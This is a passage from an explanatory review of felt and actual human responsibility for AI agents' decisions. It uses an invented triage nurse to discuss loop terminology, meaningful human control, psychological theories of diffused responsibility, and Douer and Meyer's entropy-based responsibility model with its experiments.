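# How responsible people feel for an AI agent's decisions, and how that depends on taking part in them

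## Feeling responsible, being responsible and taking part

An AI agent is a computer system or robot that makes or carries out decisions, whether or not a person approves each one. People take part in these decisions to different degrees. Some make every decision themselves and use the agent for advice, some approve its proposals one at a time, and some only watch. Researchers who study felt responsibility ask how far these people feel answerable for the outcome, and whether that feeling fits what they contributed and what others can fairly expect of them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and such oversight depends on supervisors who treat the system's decisions as their concern.

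In this invented example, a nurse works in an emergency unit during an epidemic, with more patients than beds. At the start of the week she gives an agent rules on which symptoms count for most, how to weigh a patient's chance of recovery, and what to do when two patients tie for the last bed. The agent then assigns each arrival to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home, while she watches the assignments on a screen. On the third evening it sends a man home, and he dies there. Her situation follows a simulation that van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) gave to ambulance nurses in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*.

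She may feel guilty because the rules were hers. She may just as well feel sorry for the man but no more responsible than a colleague on another floor, since she never decided anything about him. What she caused is a separate question from what she feels. He would have had a bed under a different rule, but also if the hospital had owned more beds. Whatever she feels, his family may demand an explanation, or a lawyer may demand payment.

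### Kinds of responsibility

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as theirs to answer for, and attributed responsibility is how far other people hold them responsible for it. Both are attitudes that can be mistaken, so neither settles whether the person is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of being responsible: causal responsibility, the responsibility that comes with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

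Causal responsibility, as they define it, requires being a cause of the outcome, but not necessarily the main one. By their test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The nurse's rules, the shortage of beds and the man's recorded symptoms together sufficed to send him home. Without the rules, the other two would not have sufficed, so her rules make her a cause of what happened to him. Her watching was not a cause if she had no way to step in.

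That test gives a yes or a no. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, wanted an amount, and defined causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the person uniquely contributed. For a person who chooses an action after a system has classified the case, their formula is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice and Y the system's classification. H(X) is Shannon's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. If the person's choices have nothing to do with the classifications, the ratio is 1. If the classification fixes the choice every time, it is 0. Suppose an agent recommends "ward" and "home" equally often and a nurse departs from either recommendation in one case out of ten. The uncertainty in her choice is 1 bit,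 about 0.47 bits remain once the recommendation is known, and her share is 0.47.

The formula measures a person's part in choosing after the agent makes a recommendation, which is only some of what a supervisor may have contributed. Because it takes the system's output as given, it leaves out anything she did earlier to shape that output. A nurse who wrote all the rules and then followed the agent every time would score zero. The formula also gives a nurse who departs from one recommendation in ten at random the same score as one who catches the agent's mistakes.

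Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that go with a position. According to Porter and colleagues, a properly assigned task should, among other things, be clear, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to "keep an eye on the agent" is not achievable if the agent makes several hundred assignments an hour.

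Legal liability has its own conditions. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires an act plus a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. Negligence requires that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm within the duty's scope. An employer can also be liable for what an employee did, so the hospital might have to pay for the nurse's carelessness even if it wasn't careless itself.

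Porter and colleagues distinguish being morally responsible from being rightly held morally responsible. An outcome is attributable to the nurse if she was a cause of it, could have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is then fair to ask for her reasons. It is fair to blame her only if she also fell short of a duty, or of the care that people owe one another. They hold that the agent can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

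Even specialists use the terms for responsibility inconsistently. Accountability usually means being required, or expecting, to explain and justify an outcome to someone else, but Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. In *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, Cañas (2022) points out that Spanish has one word, *responsabilidad*, for accountability, responsibility and liability. Questions in a Spanish questionnaire may therefore differ in meaning from the English originals.

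Before the man arrives, the nurse has a duty to guard against certain harms, and after he dies, she may have to answer for what happened. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the earlier duty determines what a person may later have to answer for, a principle they take from the philosopher R. A. Duff. People should ask whether the nurse's rules protected what her role obliges her to protect, and whether she checked and revised them as often as the risks called for. They should not ask whether she foresaw this particular assignment, because she gave up that kind of foresight when she handed over the assignments.

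She then owes an answer first, and blame comes later, if at all. She can justify the outcome by arguing that the rules were sound and that there was no better use of the last bed. Or she can offer an excuse, which concedes that the rules were wrong but shows why blaming her would be unfair, perhaps because nobody could have known of the gap. If she can do neither, she can be blamed.

Baum and colleagues go further and say that she must answer even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker's view poses a serious objection to this. He holds that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did, and someone who could not have foreseen the harm had no such opportunity. The reply, which Kiener developed in earlier work, is that an earlier opportunity also counts. The nurse had no chance to save this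 man that evening, but she had a chance beforehand to take precautions against deaths of this sort, and taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons. This reply works best for a nurse who really chose the rules and could change them. A nurse who ticked boxes on a form that management had already settled had much less chance to take precautions, so it is harder to see why she should be the one to answer.

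### Degrees of involvement

"Taking part" covers at least six arrangements. What separates them is mostly what happens if the person does nothing.

| What the person does | If she does nothing | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, with the agent's advice | No decision | In the loop |
| Divides the decisions with the agent | Her cases wait; the agent's go ahead | In the loop for her own cases only |
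| Approves each decision | The decision has no effect | In the loop |
| Watches, with a power to override | The decision takes effect | On the loop |
| Watches, without that power | The decision takes effect | Off the loop |
| Sets rules beforehand | The agent runs on whatever rules it already has | On the loop, in advance |

Writers use terms like "in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for example, counts people who give feedback or label data as "in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) define the terms more strictly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, which they call a gate. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them, which they call a switch. "The computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts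 unless the human vetoes in time" are one step apart on a well-known scale of automation levels, but the human's causal role differs in kind between them.

If a nurse has to approve every assignment and clicks "approve" without reading any of them, no assignment can go ahead without her, but she contributes nothing by Douer and Meyer's formula. By contrast, a nurse who can override assignments may follow every case closely and find nothing to correct. As Baum and Laux point out, her watching made no causal difference to any assignment. But she would have stopped a bad one, and that is much of what oversight is for.

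By their definition, a person who cannot intervene is not on the loop, however closely she watches. Some cases are borderline. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but cannot take part in any other way. With that switch, the nurse could shut down the whole agent, leaving every patient without an assignment, but she could not move one man from "home" to "ward". An override also gives no real chance to intervene if it expires before anyone could read the case.

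Setting rules beforehand is the easiest arrangement to overlook, because it is finished before anything happens. Baum and Laux count it as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, if the system is already in service, the limits are for a particular use, and the person who sets them can look at the results and revise them. If nobody can revisit the choice, it counts as design instead. They also stress that one person can hold several positions at once. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, be free to override the route, and have set the sensitivity of an emergency brake that acts too fast for her to stop. Similarly, the triage nurse both sets rules and watches, so describing her only as a watcher leaves out the rule-setting, where she did most.

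### Control, knowledge and meaningful human control

Philosophers usually hold that control and knowledge are each necessary for moral responsibility and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the two conditions with the example of a man who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill a woman is standing on, so that she falls and breaks her arm. The control condition concerns whether he acted freely. The knowledge condition concerns what he was aware of, which might have to include what he was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers especially dispute whether he must be aware of the alternatives.

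Ignorance is not always an excuse. If the man mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the manual unread, most philosophers would still blame him, because he was at fault when he threw it away. The same could be true of the nurse, who did not know that the agent would send this patient home. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on why she didn't know, and she has a weaker excuse if she never tried her rules on a few sample patients than if she did.

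The main dispute about control is whether a person must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Harry Frankfurt's counterexample, in which Jones does something for his own reasons while a bystander, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones had no alternative, yet he still seems responsible. The case does not support holding a supervisor without an override responsible for an agent's decision, because Jones acted, whereas the supervisor did nothing at the moment of decision. If she is responsible, it must be for something earlier, such as the rules or her agreement to the arrangement. The control at issue is the control she actually had, which may be more or less than her perceived control, her belief that she can influence what the agent does or what results.

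Meaningful human control is an attempt to apply these conditions to machines. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded it without much agreement on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the philosophical account that most later work builds on. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because she may lack the information or the options to influence what matters, as when her only task is to press a button whenever a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions instead.

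*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not with humidity. A system can behave correctly while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well but was found to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A triage agent might likewise follow the nurse's intentions on ordinary days only because the sickest patients happen to arrive by ambulance, and fail when one walks in. The condition also leaves open *whose* reasons count, so the system could track those of the nurse, the hospital or the legislator while ignoring another's.

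*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of the system. If the programmers know the agent's weaknesses but think the nurse is responsible for its use, while the nurse accepts that responsibility but overrates the agent, nobody satisfies the condition.

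The theory is not quite consistent about the role of felt responsibility. Its formal condition requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand that others may hold her to account. Yet when applied to military commanders, the theory holds that a system may fall outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty. This is much more demanding, since a nurse can know that a family will blame her and still not feel that the death was hers. On the weaker reading, whether supervisors feel responsible is a matter of their psychology, while on the stronger one, a supervisor who feels nothing is evidence that the system is out of control. Van der Waa and colleagues lean towards the stronger reading, since they make the experience of control one of three measurable parts of meaningful human control, along with the team's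 compliance with ethical guidelines and with the person's own moral values. They do not require anyone to be in the loop throughout, because a person who instructed the agent beforehand and then sees it act accordingly can also have this experience.

### How researchers measure the feeling

Most studies ask people for a rating. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), whose wording is typical, uses three sliders from 0 ("you") to 100 (the AI), on which participants mark whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The sliders measure causation, general responsibility and sanction separately, and averaging them would blur distinctions that matter a great deal to a supervisor. The scale also treats responsibility as a fixed sum to divide, which Baum and colleagues reject because two parties can each be fully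 answerable for one harm. A participant who thinks both parties are fully responsible has to mark 50, and so does one who thinks neither is. Douer and Meyer instead asked people how much they thought they had contributed, a narrower question whose answers can be compared with their measured contribution. But a person who contributed little to a result can still feel answerable for it.

Interviews let people draw such distinctions for themselves. A nurse can explain that she stands by the rules but doesn't feel the death was her doing, which a slider rating can't record. But interview studies tend to be small, the interviewer's questions can suggest the answer, and professionals may give the answer their profession expects. Timing also matters, because nurses who look back on a task know how it ended, unlike those who think aloud during it.

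Indirect measures try to avoid relying on what people are willing to say. The best known is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Researchers use it as a sign of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event by one's own action. That experience is at most related to feeling responsible, since the nurse may have no sense of having sent the man home and still lie awake worrying about her rules.

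Finally, researchers can measure what people do, such as whether they open the patient's file, how long they take and how often they override. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural measures like these with drivers' reports of control in partly automated cars. Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, but also harder to interpret. A nurse who checks every assignment may feel responsible for the patients or may expect an audit. One who never overrides may have stopped paying attention, or may have read every file and agreed with each assignment.

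## Theories that predict how responsible a person will feel

Psychologists' theories of why people feel more or less responsible for harm long predate AI agents. The theories come from research on bystanders, obedience, organisations and ordinary jobs, so applying them to the triage nurse takes some interpretation. Psychologists also disagree about whether the feeling depends on how much she contributed, how freely she chose, or the role someone gave her.

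### Sharing responsibility with others

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible when other people could also act. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested the idea on psychology students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were in fact recordings. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave her room and report the seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more students were listening.

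Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of *n* people helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of helping. With their percentages, the formula gives about 85% for one, two or five listeners, so the extra listeners did not improve the victim's chance of getting help.

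Bystanders may help less when others are present because they share the pressure to act and any blame for doing nothing, which would fall entirely on a lone bystander. A bystander who can't see what the others are doing may also tell herself that one of them must already be helping.

These reasons don't apply equally to the nurse. An agent can't share the blame with her, although its manufacturer or the hospital could. It can easily lead her to think the matter is being handled, since assigning patients is what the agent is for. A screen that shows every assignment should make her less likely to think so, because she can see for herself that the man is going home. If she is the only one with an override, she is much like the student who was alone with the victim. Diffusion therefore predicts that a lone supervisor with an override will feel quite responsible, and that she will feel less so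 if the hospital adds a second supervisor as a precaution. It predicts little about a supervisor who cannot intervene, because she has no duty to act that others could share.

However, Darley and Latané inferred felt responsibility from who went for help rather than measuring it, and their own observations show that this is risky. Students who never reported the seizure often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still struggling to decide whether to help. A supervisor who doesn't intervene may be in the same state. Her own explanation may also be unreliable, since the students who knew of other listeners said that this knowledge had not affected them.

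In one variation, the other listener introduced himself as a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. If people leave responsibility to whoever is most competent, the five students who heard this should have held back, but all of them went for help. The result doesn't support the idea that a capable partner is enough to make people feel less responsible, though five people are too few to settle the question and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill.

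### Acting for someone else

Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* describes experiments in which participants believed they were giving another man increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. An experimenter told participants to go on whenever they hesitated, and almost two-thirds continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

Milgram explained this by what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes. "Agent" here means a person who acts on another's behalf. A person in this state feels responsible *to* the authority for doing the job properly, but not *for* what the authority has him do. Milgram argued that people feel responsible for an action only if they sense that it came from themselves. Many participants told him they would never have given the shocks if it had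 been up to them.

If anything, the nurse gives the triage agent orders rather than taking them, and Milgram wrote that explaining the psychology of the leader at the top of a hierarchy requires different principles from his. But she is also an employee. If the hospital told her to supervise the agent and gave her the rules, she is in the position Milgram had in mind, and his theory predicts that she will feel answerable to the hospital for watching carefully but not answerable for the man's death. If she wrote the rules out of her own convictions, the assignments came from her in Milgram's sense, and the theory predicts that she will feel responsible for them even though the agent made them.

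A nurse who approves a triage agent's recommendations one by one might come to treat the agent as the authority. Milgram held that people respond to the appearance of authority and generally assume that an authority knows more than they do. An agent with a good record could appear authoritative and seem to know more than the nurse. But Milgram also thought that authority comes from a recognised position in a social structure. A computer program has no such position unless the hospital gives it one, for example by making nurses justify every departure from its advice.

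Another of Milgram's variations is closer to supervision. Forty participants did only supporting tasks while someone else, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the shock lever, and 37 of them stayed to the end. Milgram thought that people in such roles feel absolved both because an authority has approved the action and because someone else has physically done it. Their staying is evidence of obedience, though, and the absolution is his interpretation. The participants could also attribute the act to the person beside them. Someone supervising software has no such person, unless she thinks of its designers.

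According to Hachette Learning's *The agentic state*, an article for students, a common criticism is that nobody has been able to verify Milgram's ideas about this state. If a person's obedience is the only sign that she is in the agentic state, then using the state to explain her obedience is circular. Milgram anticipated the question and answered that the agentic state is a readiness to obey, which a person can be in without ever receiving a command. That separates the state from obedience in principle, but a researcher would still need a way to detect the readiness before the command comes.

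### Disowning harm

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people shed responsibility to protect themselves. People normally condemn themselves when they act against their own moral standards, which keeps their behaviour in check. They can escape self-condemnation by playing down their part in the harm. They may displace responsibility onto an authority, or they may diffuse it by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces, deciding as a group or acting as a crowd. Someone with ordinary standards may do this in one situation and not in another.

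In Bandura's account, people disown outcomes to avoid condemning themselves, so they should disown only the bad ones. The nurse would distance herself from the death but would have no reason to distance herself from the recoveries. We would therefore learn little about displacement from a study in which nothing goes wrong. In Milgram's account, by contrast, people see an action done under authority as the authority's, however it turns out.

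Bandura also thought that people disengage gradually. He describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. The guard said he wasn't the executioner, because he never pulled the trigger. At first he thought about the executions after he got home, but eventually they became just another job. If supervisors change in the same way over months of routine assignments, an experiment that lasts an hour will overestimate how responsible they feel later.

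According to Bandura, disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who don't make the decision and don't carry it out or see the harm. A nurse who watches an agent apply the hospital's rules fits this description almost exactly. If she wrote the rules, she made a decision, but she doesn't see a patient die at home. The information on her screen should also matter, because people in Milgram's experiments obeyed harmful orders less often when they could see and hear the victim. A nurse who reads names and histories should find it harder to disengage than one who reads case numbers.

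Bandura's theory also covers people in authority, whom Milgram left aside. Milgram's experimenter openly accepted responsibility for whatever happened, but in Bandura's view real authorities rarely do. They approve of harm indirectly, avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them, and when the harm becomes known, they blame subordinates for misunderstanding or overdoing their instructions. So people can shift responsibility down a hierarchy as well as up. A supervisor might give an agent a target, leave its logs unread, and afterwards blame the death on a malfunction. She could do this even if she had written the rules, provided she could persuade herself that the agent had misapplied them.

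His most useful distinction for measuring felt responsibility is between duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. He argues that obedient people aren't mindless extensions of somebody else, because if they were, they would stop working as soon as the boss left the room. In his account, the most effective functionaries have a strong sense of duty and feel nothing about the harm they cause. Milgram similarly distinguishes feeling responsible to someone from feeling responsible for something. A nurse who ticks "I felt responsible" on a questionnaire may mean that she watched conscientiously or that the man's death weighs on her, and a single rating can't show which.

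Bandura cites as evidence an experiment he ran with two colleagues in 1975. Participants could punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Those who set the shock level as a group punished more severely than those who set it individually. The participants' comments bear more directly on how they felt. People who punished individually, and had heard the others described in humane terms, rarely made excuses for punishment and uniformly rejected it. People who punished as a group, and had heard the others described in degrading terms, often made excuses. Because the descriptions differed as well as who set the level, comparing these comments does not show the effect of group responsibility alone.

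### Autonomy in a job

Researchers on work design wanted to know how to make employees feel more responsible. In the 1970s, Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that this depends mainly on autonomy, meaning how much discretion a job gives people over when and how they work. In their model, autonomy makes employees feel that the results are their own doing, and this experienced responsibility makes them more motivated and improves their work. Hackman and Oldham distinguished this feeling from knowledge of results, which comes from feedback, and from a sense that the work is meaningful.

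A nurse who only watches has no discretion, so the theory predicts that she will feel little responsibility. Letting her write the rules gives her discretion over how the work proceeds, so she should feel more responsible. Making her approve every assignment may have much less effect than it appears to. If she has six seconds for each and must explain every refusal, she formally makes every decision but has hardly any freedom. The theory concerns jobs over months and years, so it is better suited to explaining how a nurse feels about her post than about one patient. Unlike displacement, it should apply to good results as much as to bad ones.

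### Where the predictions part

| Account | What the feeling depends on | Nurse who only watches | Nurse who also wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | How many others could act | Strong if she alone can override, weaker with each extra watcher | Much the same |
| Agentic state | Whether the action seems her own or an authority's | Weak if she watches on the hospital's orders | Strong if she chose the rules freely |
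| Displacement | Whether she can put the harm down to someone else | Weak after harm | Stronger, unless she can blame the agent |
| Autonomy | How much discretion she has | Weak | Stronger |

Most of these theories predict that a person who only watches will feel little responsibility, so that result would not show which one is right. It would mainly be evidence against the idea that a lone watcher with an override feels the full pressure to act. Studying a nurse who wrote the rules and then watched would be more informative. She should feel responsible if responsibility depends on having made a choice, but not if it depends on contributing at the moment of decision, when she was only watching.

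An assigned role might matter separately from choice and contribution. Suppose the hospital names the nurse on the rota as the person responsible for triage, but her choice, her contribution and the agent's work all stay the same. The diffusion account predicts that she will feel more responsible, because the pressure to act now falls on her by name. Milgram and Bandura would expect her to feel a stronger duty to the hospital, but not necessarily to feel any worse about the patients. Hackman and Oldham would expect a title without discretion to change nothing.

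Studies seldom separate these possibilities, because the people who decide usually contribute more, choose more freely and have a more responsible role than the people who watch. To separate them, an experimenter would have to let some people choose rules without taking any later part in the decisions, and make others press the button under instruction.

### The responsibility quantification model

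None of these psychologists says how much responsibility a person should feel. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) quantifies one part of this, the person's causal share. Douer and Meyer are engineers who designed the model to compare systems before they are built. It predicts how responsible people will feel only if we also assume that their feelings correspond to their causal contribution.

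The model rests on entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For two possible outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, its entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads will usually be right. If it always lands heads, its entropy is 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, if a man takes his umbrella exactly when the forecast says rain, knowing the forecast removes all uncertainty about whether he takes it, but if he ignores forecasts, knowing the forecast doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

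Douer and Meyer divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The human and the machine may each do some or all of this work. The human's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's readings of the situation, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The denominator is the total uncertainty about Z. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's readings, analysis and selected action are known. Douer and Meyer attribute that remainder to the human, which is fair only if nothing else, such as a faulty connection, adds randomness.

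If the machine only classifies cases and the human always has the last word, the action is simply the human's choice X, and the machine's part is its classification Y. The formula then shrinks to the simple ratio given earlier, which can be expanded for calculation:

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

This form gives the score of 0.47 for the nurse who departs at random from one recommendation in ten. The agent recommends "ward" and "home" equally often, and the nurse chooses them equally often, so H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit. They both say "ward" in 45% of cases, both say "home" in another 45%, and disagree in each direction in 5%. The entropy of those four probabilities is 1.47 bits. Subtracting H(Y) and dividing by H(X) gives 0.47.

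| How the nurse responds to the agent | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 0 |
| Departs at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Departs at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| Ignores it | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

These results fit the paper's definitions, but they also show that "share" is a slightly misleading word. The model measures how unpredictable the action is, given the machine's part. The nurse who departs from the recommendation in 10% of cases gets credit for nearly half the result, because even occasional departures add a lot of uncertainty. The nurse who always does the opposite gets no credit, even though she reverses every assignment, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her action. The measure therefore matches a person's influence only if she isn't systematically contrary.

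The model also treats an approval and a veto alike. If the nurse reads the same cases and reaches the same verdicts, her share is the same whether the agent waits for her consent or goes ahead unless she objects. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is not always as large as people suppose, while Baum and Laux hold that the two causal roles differ in kind. They disagree less than it appears, because Douer and Meyer measure how much the person shapes the pattern of outcomes, and Baum and Laux describe what would happen if she did nothing. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't capture the practical difference between a veto that expires and an approval that can wait.

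Douer and Meyer predict a person's share of responsibility in advance by assuming that she is rational and knows how good she and the machine are at telling two kinds of case apart, such as patients who need a bed and patients who don't. They prove that her share falls as the machine gets better at this and rises as she does. In their calculations, her share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is and is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what she can see for herself.

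The nurse's share of responsibility is larger when her values differ from the agent's. If the hospital's agent is much more willing than she is to risk sending a sick patient home, she should follow it less, even if it judges symptoms much better than she does. In one example, a human whose share would be under 10% with a machine that weighs mistakes the same way has a share of 40% to 50% with one that weighs them very differently.

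### Two experiments on aided decisions

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions at Tel Aviv University with a simulated quality-control job. Participants saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so participants could not always tell the two apart by length alone. A red or green light showed a classification system's classification of the item. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

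In the first experiment, 60 students worked with two systems for 100 decisions each. One system was right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%. Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half the students and easier for the rest by changing how far the rectangles overlapped. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with systems that were good at telling intact items from defective ones. One of these systems was set to weigh mistakes the same way as the students' scoring. The other was set to catch so many defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items, and its red light was right only about half the time.

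After using each system, the students answered questions about how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers into a 1-to-7 rating of the students' own contribution. They also calculated each student's actual share from the choices, using the same formula that gave the prediction.

| Student's own view of the items | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating |
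|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and the measured shares and self-ratings at 0.94. Both correlations are very high, but each is based on six averages. They show that the model puts the conditions in nearly the right order and that students as a group noticed when they were contributing less, but not that any particular student judged her own contribution well.

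The model was far off when students with a poor view of the items worked with an accurate system that shared their priorities. They should have relied almost entirely on the light, which would have given them a share of 12%, but their share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They also did worse than the system would have done alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, since the students gave their own impression of the rectangle far more weight than it deserved. Carelessness may explain part of it, because the formula counts a random slip of the mouse as a human contribution and so gives inattentive students a higher share than attentive ones who follow the same strategy.

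A statistical analysis examined what linked the experimental condition to the students' ratings of themselves. In both experiments, the strongest link was how good the system seemed, and the students' actual contribution mattered less. If supervisors judge in the same way, an agent that merely looks competent will make them feel that they contribute little, however much they actually do. The analysis relies on correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, so it can't prove that one impression caused the other.

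None of the self-rating questions used the word "responsible", but participants also rated how far a human who works with this system "remains responsible for the classification process". Douer and Meyer emphasise that these answers varied across the conditions much as the self-ratings did. The answers were also higher than the self-ratings. Students with a poor view and an accurate system rated their own contribution at 2.5 and the human's remaining responsibility at 4.3, just above the middle of the scale. This gap would be expected if people think that part of a person's responsibility comes from having the job, but it is only suggestive, because the two ratings come from different questions about different people.

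The participants also made every decision themselves. None of them simply watched or had set the system's rules beforehand, and the worst possible result was a loss of points. Most were engineering undergraduates. The experiments therefore support the model for people who decide with advice. Extending it to supervisors requires assuming that the same relation holds when a person's share falls to zero.

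### What the model leaves out

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than two billion dollars through one trader's unauthorised deals. Its risk systems had issued a warning that the bank did not act on, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases, given how many false alarms these systems raise. The original model can't answer this question because it averages over many decisions, while an inquiry examines only one.

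So they propose two measures for a single event. One compares what the person believed, after taking everything into account, with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. The closer her final belief lies to what the machine's information supports, the smaller her share in forming it. The other measure concerns how reasonable her action was. It compares the expected value U of the action she took with that of the best action open to her, given what she knew at the time:

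reasonableness = e^U(action taken) / e^U(best action)

If she took the best action, her score is 1. If her action was worth 1 unit and the best was worth 2, her score is about 0.37. But the score depends on the units. Doubling every value lowers her score to 0.14, even though her choice is no better or worse than before. People using the measure in an inquiry would first have to agree on how many units a life or a hospital bed is worth.

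The reasonableness measure includes some foresight, since it is based on what the nurse knew that evening and not on how things turned out, but it still leaves out duty. A nurse who read every file and agreed with every assignment has a share of zero, and so does a nurse who slept through her shift. Douer and Meyer say that role responsibility is a separate matter, and one of their main worries is that organisations will give people a duty to supervise without the power to make a difference.

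Rules that the nurse wrote beforehand, and the hospital's decision to use an agent, are harder to add to the formula. One reason is that the formula takes the machine's output as given. Another is that entropy measures variation, so something that never varies has zero entropy. If the same rules apply to every patient that week, they add nothing to the uncertainty about any of them, even if different rules would have sent half the patients somewhere else. The same is true of the decision to use the agent. Someone could compare many weeks under different sets of rules and calculate how much the outcomes depended on who wrote the rules. That would measure the influence of rule-writers in general, but it wouldn't show how one of them should feel about one death.

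If people feel only as responsible as their contribution warrants, a nurse who wrote the rules and then only watched should feel no responsibility. Douer and Meyer don't fully accept this. They warn that telling people they are responsible for what a machine did can make them blame themselves even when they contributed very little, which could happen only if people can feel far more responsible than their contribution justifies.

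## Studies of people working with agents on triage and firefighting

The theories differ most about a person who sets an agent's rules and then only watches it apply them. Van der Waa and colleagues put seven health professionals in that position and in two others where they still made decisions themselves. They concluded that the professionals did not feel responsible when they only supervised, even though they could set the agent's rules beforehand. Researchers from the same two Dutch institutions, the applied research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, have since run two larger experiments with similar arrangements.

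### Team design patterns

Two of the three studies, both on triage, describe their arrangements as team design patterns. A team design pattern is a general, reusable description of how people and agents share a task, including who does what and when work passes from one to the other. Each pattern has a simple drawing of people and machines lifting blocks that stand for tasks, and a list of its requirements, advantages and disadvantages.

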